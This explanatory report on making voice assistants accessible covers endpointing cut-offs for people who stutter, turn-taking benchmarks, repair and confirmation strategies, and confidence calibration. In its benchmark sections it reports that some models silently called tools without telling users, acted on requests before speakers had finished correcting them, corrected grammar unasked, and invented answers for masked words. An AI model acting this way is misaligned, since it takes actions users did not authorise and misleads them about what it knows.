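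The longer limit helps her if cut-offs waste enough of her time. If each failed attempt wastes eight seconds, she loses an average of about three seconds per request with the short limit. With the longer limit, she loses half a second to failed attempts. If that limit also adds 1.2 seconds of waiting, she loses 1.7 seconds in total, which is still less than with the short limit. A fluent user waits an extra 1.2 seconds on every request and gains nothing.

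This calculation makes the short limit look better than it is, because it assumes that a second attempt is no harder than the first. Someone who blocks on the word "ten" may well block on it again, and hurrying can make speech worse. Starting again also takes effort, and Senette found that Alexa generally treated each utterance as an independent request, so a pause or restart could force the user to start the whole exchange over.

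### Apple's study of people who stutter

Lea and colleagues measured the trade-off at Apple. They surveyed 61 people who stutter in mid-2022 and tested the company's software on recordings from 91 people who stutter, including 53 from the survey. The paper was published in April 2023, so its error rates describe old software. Its account of cut-offs is still the standard one, and *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* (2026) cites it for the claim that endpointing disadvantages people who stutter.

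Of the survey participants, all in the United States, 12 had a mild stutter, 31 a moderate one and 18 a severe one. Of the 59 who had used a voice assistant, 36 said cut-offs kept them from using it more, and 34 said it didn't understand their speech well enough. Forty-four of the 57 people who had experienced cut-offs blamed a pause or block. One said the cut-offs created pressure to rush, "which makes my speech worse". Severity made no clear difference to how often people used the technology.

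Other reasons were unrelated to timing or accuracy. Twenty-two participants did not want other people to hear them talking to an assistant, and 13 said speaking took too much physical effort. When the researchers asked all 61 to imagine a system that understood them accurately, 53 were at least somewhat interested, but some still preferred to type.

For the recordings, people made up 121 commands from prompts such as "Find the lyrics to a song that you like", and most also dictated ten text messages. The researchers calculated the word error rate (WER) against the intended transcript and checked how often the system misidentified the request.

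| Stutter | Speakers | WER | Requests misinterpreted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 25 | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Moderate | 44 | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| Severe | 22 | 49.2% | 18.4% |

For people with a severe stutter, the recogniser got about half the words wrong, yet the system still identified the right request about four times in five. Those figures probably don't include the effect of the system cutting speakers off, because only 1.6% of the recogniser's errors were missing words. A system that stops listening halfway through a command should miss many.

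Lea and colleagues tested Apple's endpointer separately, on the 41 people who joined in the second round of recording, all with a moderate or severe stutter. Many times a second, the endpointer estimated the probability that the user had finished, from the length of the silence and how likely the latest word was to be the last. It stopped listening when the estimate passed a threshold, which Apple had set so that the endpointer cut off 3% of requests from the general population. It cut off 23.8% of requests from the 41 people who stutter, and more than half of the requests from seven of them. People who blocked more often were cut off more often.

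The first of the team's three changes was to raise the threshold. They used recordings from the first round to choose three new values, one each for speakers with a mild, moderate or severe stutter, aiming for a 3% cut-off rate in each group. They then applied all three to the second group.

| Endpointer threshold | Requests cut off | Median wait after the user finishes | Wait exceeded one time in 20 |
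|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s | 1.27 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s | 2.75 s |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s | 3.17 s |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s | 3.84 s |

The paper's best-known result, a 79.1% fall in cut-offs, comes from the mildest change, which added about 1.2 seconds to the median wait. Waiting longer helped less. Moving from the moderate to the severe threshold added another 0.9 seconds and prevented fewer than two more cut-offs per hundred requests.

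The other two changes concerned the transcript. The team adjusted the recogniser's decoder to favour likely phrases and penalise extra words, which cut WER from 25.4% to 12.4%. They also added a clean-up step that deleted fillers and improbable repetitions, which on its own cut WER to 18.1%. Together the two changes cut WER to 9.9%, and misinterpreted requests fell from 10.4% to 5.4%. However, the adjusted decoder may do worse on rare words, and the clean-up can turn "so so happy" into "so happy".

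Five years of general progress in speech recognition reduced errors less than the two transcript changes did. When the researchers ran all the recordings through Apple's archived recognisers, WER was about a third lower with the 2022 version than with the 2017 version. The transcript changes cut it by 61%, using recordings from 50 people and without training a new recogniser. The comparison is rough, because the 61% comes from the 41 people in the second round and the five-year figure from all 91. It is still evidence against the idea that disabled users need only wait for recognition to improve.

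Nobody used the modified system live, so the study can't show whether people would accept a 1.7-second wait or speak differently once they stopped expecting interruptions.

### Who decides when the turn is over

When the paper came out, Apple already offered a setting that makes Siri wait longer for people to finish speaking. AppleVis' *How to Make Siri Wait Longer for You to Finish Speaking* (2022) described the setting, which was new in iOS 16 that September. Apple's *Change Siri volume and speaking rate* lists three choices, Default, Longer and Longest, but gives no durations. iPhone Life's *How to Change Siri Voice Response Time* estimates them at roughly two, three and four seconds. iPhone Life is a tips site, however, and its figure for the default seems long beside the 0.45-second median in Apple's own study.

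With a setting, the system replies to fluent users as fast as before, and people who need more time have to change it only once. But they have to know it exists, and it is in the phone's accessibility menu, where someone who doesn't think of stuttering as a disability may never look. A fixed setting also poorly suits the 40 survey participants whose speech varied from day to day.

A button avoids the guesswork. On an iPhone, Siri keeps listening for as long as the user holds the button, according to MacRumors. In Lea and colleagues' survey, all 27 people whose devices had such a feature found it useful, and some said they felt less rushed. This is the strongest evidence for any of the remedies, because it comes from people who had used the feature in daily life. But holding a button for ten seconds can be impossible for someone with cerebral palsy, and smart speakers across the room do not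 offer this option. Tapping once to start and once to stop, as in most dictation tools, needs less strength, but the user has to remember the second tap. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) nevertheless recommends offering a button to people with dementia, partly because two participants had so much trouble with the wake word that the researchers had to exclude them from the accuracy analysis.

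The same paper found that speakers with dementia talked more slowly, and suggests that systems adapt their timing to the user. An adaptive endpointer could lengthen its limit for someone who often resumes speaking just after a cut-off. It should not rely only on counting stutters, because *Cripping AI* points out that some people who stutter sound fluent by replacing every word they would block on, and searching for an easier word can take time. An adaptive system also has to make mistakes before it learns, so it offers little benefit to a new user or someone who calls their bank once a year.

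Another remedy, called semantic endpointing, is to use meaning as well as silence to judge whether someone has finished speaking. "Set a timer for" is unfinished, so the system can wait longer after "for" than after "minutes". Some products run a small language model on the transcript whenever the user falls silent, to estimate whether the sentence is complete. *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders* (2026) cites such tools from AssemblyAI, Speechmatics and LiveKit. In 2025, LiveKit advertised a version that it said cut interruptions by 39%.

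Using meaning to tell whether someone has finished speaking works best when they pause in an obviously incomplete sentence. It helps less if a person says "call Anna", blocks, and then adds "Maria". If a person with aphasia says "timer… ten" as a complete request, a model trained on full sentences may keep waiting. Transcription errors can also mislead the model. Apple's endpointer used clues from the words and still cut off almost a quarter of requests, although today's language models are much better at detecting whether a sentence is complete.

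A good design would use the meaning of what the user says to choose a sensible default, offer a longer limit to people who want one, and provide a button for anyone who can press it.

### Tests of newer systems

Researchers have begun to test whether speech-to-speech models judge the end of a turn any better. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these models in April 2026, along with a cascade of Whisper, GPT-4o and a speech synthesiser. It used 100 recordings of people asking for help with tasks such as booking a flight or changing a payment account. The recordings contained fillers, pauses, hesitations, false starts and self-corrections.

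| System | Replied | Replies that began before the user finished | Replied without interrupting | Mean time to the answer | Task done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 96 of 100 | 13.5% | 83 of 100 | 6.9 s | 60% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 92 | 14.1% | 79 | 7.3 s | 49% |
| Grok | 94 | 25.5% | 70 | 6.7 s | 43% |
| Cascade | 100 | 33.0% | 67 | 10.1 s | 45% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 78 | 19.2% | 63 | 4.3 s | 54% |
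| Ultravox | 96 | 47.9% | 50 | 8.4 s | 41% |

Lin and colleagues define the reply rate as the share of turns with a naturally timed response, but it must count replies regardless of timing, because the cascade scores 100% while interrupting a third of the time. The interruption percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases only as shares of the replies, so a system that often fails to reply has fewer chances to interrupt. The table therefore includes a column, calculated from the other two, for replies that did not interrupt. Gemini Live 3.1, the fastest system, drops to fifth place on that measure. It was silent in 22 cases, and in 86% of those it had called at least one of the tools for the task without telling the user.

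A slow system does not necessarily wait for the user to finish. The cascade took longest to answer and still interrupted a third of the time, because its delay came mostly from processing. When a person pauses often, the system decides too early that they have finished, then takes ten seconds to respond to half a request.

A system can also act too early without speaking. In one recording, the speaker asked for a flight to Rome on 1 June and then changed it to Milan on 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome 2.3 seconds before the speaker had finished. This matters for older people, who correct themselves more often than younger people and pause more often and for longer, according to *Evaluating Older Users' Experiences with Commercial Dialogue Systems* (2019). In Lin and colleagues' results, self-corrections were the weakest category for three of the six systems and pauses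 were the weakest only for GPT-Realtime, although they write that pauses were the weakest for most systems.

The recordings are of real people, mostly on ordinary microphones, but there were only 12 speakers, and the paper mentions no disabled person among them. The researchers gave the speakers scenarios and spread the types of disfluency across them, so the recordings capture how people hesitate while acting out a task. The results can't show how the systems would handle a block lasting several seconds, which is a harder test.

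Other teams have since run newer models on the same recordings. Gander, a model described in *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (2026), decides once a second whether to listen or speak before choosing any words. It replied every time and interrupted in only 8% of cases, but completed 40% of tasks correctly. In *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that NVIDIA's system interrupted in 51 to 54% of cases, usually by saying something like "Okay, I am here" during a pause.

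NVIDIA's system keeps listening while it speaks, so even when it replies early, its eventual action usually takes account of the whole request. An older assistant that replies early misses the rest of the sentence. Both kinds of early reply count equally toward the interruption rate. Saying "Okay, I am here" may reassure someone who has lost their thread, but it could be maddening for someone in the middle of a stuttering block. One of Lea and colleagues' participants compared assistants that cut them off to people who try to speak for them.

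Lin's comparison did not include OpenAI's GPT-Live, which has no separate turn detector. He and colleagues tested it in September 2026 on synthetic sentences with a 1.5-second silence in the middle. A system succeeded only if it said nothing during the silence and replied afterwards. GPT-Live succeeded in 23 of 30 cases, GPT-Realtime-2.1 in 26 of 30, and Gemini Live in 13 of 28. A cascade with a half-second limit always spoke during the silence.

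GPT-Live's result is largely due to a slow connection. Its replies reached the listener about 1.5 seconds after it produced them, and by then the user had often resumed speaking. According to timings from OpenAI's server, GPT-Live spoke during 28 of the 30 pauses. GPT-Realtime probably benefited in the same way, since a half-second limit should have ended the turn well within the pause, but its server does not report the times needed to check. The researchers told GPT-Live to correct the user's grammar on request, which may have encouraged it to interrupt, since some of its interruptions were unrequested grammar corrections. Even so, the test gives no reason to think that removing the turn detector has solved the problem for people who pause.

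*D2* (2026) shows the same trade-off within a single speech-to-speech model. When the model processed sound in pieces of 0.08 seconds, it replied about 0.5 seconds after the user finished but waited through only 21% of pauses. With pieces of about one second, it replied after 1.4 seconds and waited through 62% of pauses.

None of these newer tests reports results for disabled speakers, and research on stuttering has mostly addressed other problems. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 papers on stuttered speech and technology, of which 170 dealt with identifying stutters, usually by sorting short clips into types. Its list of research areas has no category for deciding when a system should reply.

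### Time limits before the user speaks

An endpointer measures silence after the user has started speaking. Many systems also limit how long a user can take to begin, and this is often the bigger problem for people who use AAC. Someone might spend a minute building "I need to change my appointment" on a speech-generating device and then play the whole sentence. An endpointer can process that sentence correctly, but the phone line may already have repeated its question or hung up. If the person plays each word as they select it, the endpointer can mistake any gap for the end of the turn. W3C's *Cognitive Accessibility Research Modules* (2026) warn that AAC users may need significantly more time before a system moves on.

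W3C's *Natural Language Interface Accessibility User Requirements* (2022) says that a system should not limit response time without a compelling reason. If a limit is unavoidable, the system should warn users before it begins and let them adjust it, remove it or extend it when prompted. A ticket line that holds a seat while the caller pays may have a compelling reason for a limit, but an appointment line with a menu rarely does. Both W3C documents are nonbinding drafts. The 2026 modules note that US telecommunications rules already call for equipment that people can operate without time-dependent controls.

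The 2022 requirements also propose a mode in which the system periodically reminds the user that it is waiting. W3C says this should be optional, because reminders can distract people or make them anxious. But if a slow system is completely silent, some people with cognitive disabilities may assume it has not received their answer and give it again. A light or soft tone that stays on while the system listens would show that it is waiting without hurrying the user, though a light would not help blind users or anyone on a phone call.

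### The pace of the system's own speech

Listening also takes time, and callers can't look back at a spoken menu. W3C's 2026 modules criticise the common assumption that callers can remember about seven options. People with impaired working memory can hold fewer, sometimes only two or three. Menus are easier to follow when they name the option before the digit, as in "for the help desk, press 1", because callers can decide whether they want the help desk and then listen for the digit. If the menu says "press 1 for the help desk", they have to remember the digit while they decide. A pause before "press 1" gives them time to decide, and they can forget each option once they reject it.

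A well-paced menu works only if each option makes sense on its own. A caller choosing between "billing", "accounts" and "sales" has to compare all three. Advertisements add more to remember, and W3C advises leaving them out. An open question such as "How can I help?" removes the menu, but the caller then has to produce a sentence unprompted, which can be difficult for people with aphasia and for some autistic people under stress. W3C therefore recommends keeping a menu as a fallback. It also suggests switching to a simpler or more explanatory prompt when a caller takes a long time to answer. W3C reports that these measures have improved voice systems for the general population, but researchers have tested only some of them with people who have cognitive disabilities.

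People also want speech at different speeds. Many blind people use a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, and experienced users often set it far faster than conversation, so a slow assistant wastes their time. Someone with dementia or a hearing loss may need slower speech than the default. Users therefore need to be able to change the speed. On iPhones with iOS 17 or later, Siri has a speaking-rate slider, and a paired Apple Watch uses the phone's setting. W3C suggests letting people say "Slow down!" instead of searching through menus. It also asks for longer pauses between phrases, which give the listener time to think without slowing every word.

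Both groups benefit if users can ask the system to repeat what it said, which is one of W3C's 2022 requirements. Someone who misses a number can hear it again without restarting the call, and people who want fast speech never have to use the command.

Fast listeners also want to interrupt. A regular caller who knows the right option is 4 shouldn't have to hear the first three. But a system that stops whenever it detects a voice is hard to use for people who murmur while they listen or make involuntary sounds. Pipecat and LiveKit, the two frameworks Popoca Moran and colleagues built their phone agents with, stop by default after 0.2 and 0.5 seconds of speech, regardless of the words. GPT-Live has no such setting, but in He and colleagues' tests a short "ok" or "mhm" derailed only one of its 30 answers, compared with half of GPT-Realtime's. The cascade was never derailed because it did not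 listen while it was speaking, so a caller could not have interrupted it to skip a menu either.

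## What the system does when it is unsure what was said

Repair is what a user and a system do to correct a misunderstanding. When people talk to one another, someone starts a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, according to a survey of twelve languages cited in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026). The speaker may notice the problem ("at seven, I mean eight") or the listener may ("who?"), and either of them can supply the right word.

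If someone says "call Maria" to a phone and the recogniser can't distinguish "Maria" from "Mario", the phone can resolve the uncertainty in several ways, which require different amounts of effort.

| Form of repair | What happens | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a repeat | The system asks the user to say that again | Say the whole request again |
| Confirming | The system asks "Call Maria?" | Answer yes or no |
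| Offering choices | The system asks "Maria or Mario?" | Pick one |
| Correcting one word | The user says "Maria", and the system puts it into the request | Say the misheard word |
| Undoing | The system calls Mario | Notice the mistake and cancel |

Under W3C's 2022 requirements, a system should offer a menu of relevant choices when it cannot process what the user said, ask for confirmation before irreversible actions, and let the user reverse any action that can be reversed.

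### Why "please say that again" fails

If a system understands each attempt 40% of the time, a request takes 2.5 attempts on average, and the first three attempts all fail in 22% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). For someone whose attempts succeed 95% of the time, the first three all fail in only about one in 8,000 requests, so a designer with fluent speech may never hear "please say that again" three times in a row.

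A success rate of 40% is realistic. *Design Recommendations Based on Speech Analysis for Disability-Friendly Interfaces* (2023) describes a home-automation experiment with disabled users in which the system misrecognised 25 of one participant's 47 utterances. It misrecognised all four utterances from another participant, three of which were attempts to rephrase, and that person did not want to keep using speech.

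The calculation also makes the system look better than it is, because it assumes that each attempt is independent of the last. *NUVA*, a paper on speech software for aphasia therapy, notes that the articulation errors in dysarthria tend to be highly consistent. Someone may have trouble with every word that begins with "s", so if the system misses "spoon" once, it will probably miss it again. Suppose that half of a person's requests succeed 75% of the time and the other half, which contain difficult sounds, succeed 5% of the time. The average success rate is still 40%, but the chance of three failures in a row is 44% instead of 22%. If the person never gave up, the average request would take almost 11 attempts.

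Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts (2006), in *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, measured this dependence in 152 calls to an automated train-information line. The system got 43% of the information wrong when a user first tried to correct an error, 57% on the second try and 63% on the third. Part of the increase is selection, since only people whose earlier corrections had failed made a third one, but the simple calculation leaves out this selection effect.

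People also change how they speak when a machine misunderstands them. In a study of 39 students calling a system with a 1990s speech recogniser, corrections were louder, longer and higher in pitch than other turns, and 52% of them sounded over-articulated, compared with 12% of other turns. The system misrecognised 70% of the over-articulated corrections and 52% of the other corrections. Modern recognisers probably cope better with exaggerated speech.

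Repeating is also tiring. In Lea and colleagues' survey, 22 of the 59 people who had used a voice assistant said they often or always tried to revise what they said because of recognition errors. One wrote that after so much repetition it was "quicker and easier for me to just use my hands", an option that someone with cerebral palsy may not have.

One improvement is to ask the speaker to repeat only the doubtful part of a sentence. The system in *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) identifies that part by quoting the words on either side. A language model then replaces it and leaves the rest of the transcript unchanged. On recordings of meetings and dinner parties, this cut the word error rate by up to 24%.

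Parashar and colleagues trained their detector to flag words that would probably be recognized correctly on a cleaner second hearing, rather than every word that is probably wrong. Asking for a repeat is pointless if the word will be misrecognized again. But their method assumes that noise caused the error and that the speaker can repeat the word in better conditions. A person with dysarthria often can't say the word more clearly. A detector for that person would have to learn from their own repeated attempts which words are worth asking for again, and there might be few.

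Users can start this kind of repair too. *User-Initiated Repetition-Based Recovery in Multi-Utterance Dialogue Systems* (Nguyen, Renkens and colleagues, 2021) describes an Apple system in which the user repeats just the misheard word and the software merges it into the original request. This suits someone who can say one word clearly but finds a whole sentence exhausting.

It is hard for a system to ask a good clarifying question. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) used a single language model to judge 141 clarifying questions from a spoken dialogue system, and reports that about 60% were both natural and effective. Most of the poor questions came when the recogniser had missed words altogether, because the system had to ask about something that was not in its transcript.

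A system can detect that its questions are not working by recognising when a caller is correcting an earlier error. Software that Litman and colleagues trained to do this misclassified 16% of turns, compared with 29% when no turn was labelled a correction. After two failed corrections, a system should stop asking for repeats and instead offer choices, switch to another mode, or transfer the caller to a human.

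### When to act, confirm or ask

The best response to uncertainty depends on how likely the system is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much effort the user needs to try again. Let p be the probability that the system has understood. R is the cost to the user of getting the request through again, C is the cost of answering a confirmation question, and D is the extra damage that a wrong action does, beyond the need to repeat the request. The expected costs are:

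Act: (1 − p) × (R + D)

Confirm: C + (1 − p) × R

Ask for a repeat: R

Acting is better than confirming when (1 − p) × D is less than C. Confirming is better than asking when p × R is more than C.

When a system plays the wrong song, stopping it takes the user perhaps four seconds, about as long as answering "Did you want Abba?" Confirming a music request therefore can't be worthwhile, and the system should either play its best guess or ask again. If sending a payment to the wrong person means an hour of phone calls to the bank, the system should skip the confirmation only when it is more than 99.9% sure, which in practice it never is.

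The time it takes to repeat a request also depends on how often the system recognizes the user's speech correctly. If each attempt takes eight seconds, a person whose requests succeed 95% of the time needs about 8.4 seconds on average, and a person whose requests succeed 40% of the time needs 20.

| | User understood 95% of the time | User understood 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the request again | 8.4 s | 20 s |
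| Play the best guess, instead of asking again, if the chance that it is right exceeds | 32% | 17% |
| Ask "Pay Maria?", instead of asking for a repeat, if the chance that it is right exceeds | 48% | 20% |

The harder it is for someone to make themselves understood, the more readily the system should offer its best guess. The train information phone line that Litman and colleagues studied instead rejected the whole utterance and asked the caller to repeat it whenever its confidence fell below a fixed threshold.

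These figures hold only if the system reliably recognizes "yes" and "no". If "yes" also takes 2.5 attempts, confirming takes ten seconds and the 20% in the table rises to 50%. For payments, mishearing "no" as "yes" is more dangerous than the delay. If the system's best guess is wrong 20% of the time and it hears one "no" in ten as "yes", 2% of payments will go to the wrong person despite the confirmation. Confirming with a key press would be safer for anyone who can manage one.

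How the system confirms also matters. One version of the train line confirmed each detail explicitly, and another confirmed implicitly, by mentioning in passing what it had understood. Litman and colleagues cite earlier research which found that implicit confirmation of something wrong confuses people, because they do not know how to object. Callers made 1.3 corrections per task with explicit confirmation, 4.6 with implicit confirmation and 7.1 with none. They preferred the explicit version to the implicit one, even though it took slightly more turns. But the explicit version also asked all the questions itself, which makes callers' answers easier to predict, so these results can't be due to confirmation alone.

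The harm from medication errors is harder to measure in seconds. Suppose someone asks whether they can take a second dose of one medicine, and the system hears the name of another. Answering a question doesn't look like an action, so the system doesn't ask for confirmation, and its answer may be correct for the wrong drug. The system should repeat the name and dose in its answer so that the user has a chance to notice the mistake. Undoing an error can also come too late, since deleting an entry that wrongly records a tablet as taken doesn't help a user who has already relied on it and skipped the dose.

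### Whether confidence scores can be trusted

All these decisions depend on p, which the system has to estimate. Most recognisers give each word a confidence score between 0 and 1. Scores are calibrated if they match accuracy, so that 80% of the words scored 0.8 are correct. A developer then picks a threshold and has the system confirm anything below it.

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested the confidence scores of nine speech recognisers, including Amazon's, Google's and Whisper. About half of the words that the scores flagged were correct, and the scores missed about half of the errors. These results overstate how well the scores would work in a live system, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each transcript after the fact. Words that a recogniser leaves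 out have no score. When 36 people corrected transcripts, they removed just under half of the errors whether or not the doubtful words were underlined. None of them had a visual, hearing, reading or writing impairment.

W3C warns that prompts to repeat or confirm are appropriate only if the system's confidence correlates strongly with its accuracy for people with speech-related disabilities. Developers should check this in real use before relying on the prompts. Without that correlation, the system will ask users to repeat or confirm words it recognized correctly and will act on words it got wrong.

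The closest evidence comes from *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues, 2025), which used recordings of people with Parkinson's disease and a smaller set, TORGO, from speakers with mild to moderate dysarthria. When a language model corrected the transcripts, it made useful changes more often where the recogniser's confidence was low. But the confidence scores were misleadingly high. On TORGO the recogniser had a word error rate of 10.8%, yet even the utterances with below-average confidence had a mean score of 0.95. No single threshold for sending a transcript to the language model worked best for all the recordings. The best threshold was 0.9 on sentences that many participants had read aloud, 0.5 on the Parkinson's speakers' other utterances and 0.6 on TORGO.

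Other speech technology has the same problem. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, reports that systems for detecting voice disorders and depression can rank speakers correctly but give misleading scores for certain groups. It also cites a proof that when groups differ in how often the predicted condition occurs, no imperfect score can both be calibrated within every group and have equal error rates across groups at every threshold. A well-calibrated voice interface will therefore ask people with dysarthria for confirmation more often than others, because it misunderstands them more often. If the developer evens out the number of prompts, the extra mistakes go through unchecked.

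A product can also show users how accurate to expect it to be. Relate, an app that learns to recognise one person's speech, shows each user whether to expect high, medium or low accuracy, according to *How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition*. These ratings are a crude form of calibration, but they are specific to the person.

### When a model fills the gap

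A system can use a language model to replace a doubtful word with one that fits the context, instead of asking the user. Hernandez and colleagues trained a language model on 130,000 pairs of faulty and correct transcripts. In one example, the model changes "how many rafelles" to "how many refills", the kind of correction that someone ordering a prescription needs.

Without the confidence scores, the model cut WER from 15.6% to 4.7% on the sentences that many participants had read. On the Parkinson's speakers' other utterances WER rose slightly, and on TORGO it nearly doubled, from 10.8% to 20.0%. The model had probably been trained on many of the shared sentences, so the large gain comes from recognising familiar requests. In one sentence, "cub bear teased his papa", the recogniser got every word right, but the model changed "teased" to "asked". Forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in its training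 data and forms of "tease" only seven times. Giving the model the confidence scores stopped it from changing words to which the recogniser gave high confidence, and WER on TORGO fell to 10.6%, slightly below the 10.8% without correction.

Context therefore helps most when a user wants what many other people want, such as a timer or a refill. It is risky with an unusual name or a rare medicine, because the model may replace it with something more common, and the error is hard to notice when the result reads smoothly. Context can also be little help in aphasia. A person may say one drink when they mean another, and both are sensible requests. Only asking the person to confirm would reveal the mistake, and only if they can tell that the word is wrong.

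Models that work directly on audio also tend to guess. In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of short conversations and longer speech and used noise to cover the word that contained the answer to a question. They gave a model full marks if it identified what was missing and asked for it, half marks for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and none for an invented answer. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the seven models they tested.

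| Model | Correct answers, short conversations | Repair score, short conversations | Correct answers, longer speech | Repair score, longer speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5 | 63.0 | 65.7 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 25.4 | 43.8 | 36.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2 | 6.2 | 40.6 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3 | 1.0 | 53.5 | 5.4 |

In one recording, a speaker says that some city is their favourite, but noise covers the name, and the models shown in the paper all named a city anyway. The test is a little harsh, because the models were answering questions about other people's conversations and could not ask anyone to repeat themselves, and their instructions did not mention asking. These are also older models. But most of them did much better when the noise covered a longer stretch, which is worrying for atypical speech. They could tell when a large part of the sentence was missing,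 but often overlooked a single missing word, the kind of gap that a slurred or blocked word leaves.

Allowing a model to say it does not know helps only somewhat. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2-Audio, a speech model, and a cascade of Whisper and a text model questions that a recording did not answer. On recordings of human readers, and with instructions that allowed the systems to say they did not know, Qwen2-Audio still answered 70% of these questions and the cascade 68%.

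The cascade did far better on synthetic speech. Asked the same 126 unanswerable questions about matching recordings, it answered 11% when the recordings used a synthetic voice and 66% when they used a human one. Nesterenko and colleagues attribute the difference to transcription, since Whisper made more errors on human readers, such as writing "Ontario" for "Monterey". A cascade that usually declines to answer such questions when the voice is clear and synthetic may start guessing when its transcripts get worse, and transcripts are much worse for speakers with dysarthria.

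In tests by Nesterenko and colleagues, asking Qwen2-Audio the same question several times and looking for disagreement predicted invented answers no better than chance. The model answered each unanswerable question ten times, and in 92% of cases it made the same choice, to answer or not, every time. A small program that read the model's internal state before it replied did better. Given one question that the model would answer wrongly and one that it would handle properly, the program could tell which was which 77% of the time. That would be useful for deciding when to ask the user, although the result rests on only 25 questions that the model handled properly.

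Users also correct themselves mid-sentence, and voice agents often miss the correction. When speakers did this in Lin and colleagues' tests, the best system, GPT-Realtime, completed 59% of the tasks correctly, and the cascade completed only 18%. These percentages fit 17 recordings, with 10 successes for GPT-Realtime and 3 for the cascade. An agent that has already acted on the first version of a request has to undo that action as well as catch the correction.

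Few tests would detect this. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviewed 91 evaluations of voice agents and found that only 13 checked what the agent had done, rather than what it had said or planned to do. An agent that apologises for a misunderstanding but leaves the wrong booking in place could pass most of the others.

### How a conversational model should treat atypical speech

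A conversational model can be rude in ways that an old phone menu could not. Most of the evidence for this comes from what people who stutter have told researchers, and there are few experiments.

A model should not finish people's sentences. One participant in Lea and colleagues' survey compared being cut off by a voice assistant to having people speak for them, and said this made them want to use one even less. Developers will be tempted to have models that predict the next word well finish users' sentences, because this makes replies faster.

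The system should also not comment on how someone speaks unless they ask. Another participant was nervous before using speech recognition because they believed it would work only if they didn't stutter, and a remark such as "take your time" would confirm that the system had noticed their stutter. Lea and colleagues also cite a project in which 39 people who stammer wanted to "stammer openly". The risk of unwanted comments is real, since GPT-Live has corrected users' grammar without being asked.

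A model also should not infer a diagnosis, because software that tries to do so makes systematic mistakes. *Beyond Global Metrics* (2025) found that a system for detecting voice disorders rated most healthy older people as more likely than not to have one. A model that did this in conversation might treat an 80-year-old as ill because of their age. The model needs to detect that a user pauses for a long time, but it can wait longer without inferring the cause.

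Simplified or childish replies make a similar mistake, because they treat unclear speech as a sign of poor understanding. W3C wants language to be no more complex than necessary for everyone, with a simpler mode that users can request, which seems right. But its 2026 draft also suggests simpler prompts for callers who are slow to answer. These help a caller who did not understand the question, but they may insult one who is typing a reply on a speech-generating device. Offering to explain the question would serve both, since a caller who understood it can ignore the offer.

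A good objection to the rule against finishing sentences is that some people want the help. For a person with aphasia, a suggestion could end a long search for a word. People who find speaking physically hard may also prefer to say only half a sentence. Hernandez and colleagues cite work on AAC for people with dysarthria in which adapting a language model to the individual improved its predictions of their messages. Lea and colleagues' participants objected specifically to a machine that took over while they were still speaking. A system can serve both groups if it stays quiet by default and suggests words only when the user asks or has turned suggestions on. It should offer them as choices the user can reject, and never act on a sentence it completed as if the user had said it.

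## Ways to use the system without speaking or hearing

Almost every form of repair requires the user to speak and hear. Some people can't speak or can't hear, and others prefer not to speak because it tires them or because strangers would overhear. They need another way to use the system, and it matters when the system offers it.

A fallback is another way to use the system, offered after speech fails. An equal alternative is available from the start and does the same job with comparable effort. If a pharmacy's phone line asks callers to say what they want and mentions the keypad only after three failed attempts, the keypad is a fallback. It is an equal alternative if the greeting is "For a refill, press 1 or say 'refill'" and callers can do everything with the keys that they can do by voice.

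To count as equal, an alternative to voice has to offer the same functions. An app that switches lights on but can't set a reminder is not equal to a speaker that does both. The alternative also has to take comparable time and effort. Typing is three to four times slower than speaking, according to *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*, so a typed command will rarely be as fast as a spoken one, but saved commands can close much of the gap.

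Users should not have to fail at speaking before the system offers them another way to respond. If the pharmacy's line plays a five-second prompt three times, waiting seven seconds after each, before it mentions the keypad, a caller who cannot speak waits 36 seconds on every call.

Privacy has to be the same too. Other passengers on a bus can hear an account number played from a speech-generating device, but not one that a customer taps in. Finally, users should be able to use the system without help. Jaddoh, Loizides and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 adults with dysarthria for *An Interaction Framework for Designing Systems for Virtual Home Assistants*, and one said a voice assistant "would give my wife a break" from looking things up.

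### Who can use what

Some of these methods replace speaking, some replace hearing, and a few replace both. A hard-of-hearing person with clear speech may need captions but not a keyboard.

| Method | Replaces | Whom it can serve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | Speaking | People who can write and use a keyboard | Slow, and needs free hands |
| Touch tiles | Speaking | People who find it easier to recognise a command than to produce one | Only the commands on the tiles |
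| Switches and eye gaze | Speaking | People who control one movement, or only their eyes | Slow |
| Non-verbal sounds | Words | People who can make a few distinct sounds | Few commands |
| Sign language | Speaking, and hearing if the system signs back | Deaf people who sign | Still experimental |
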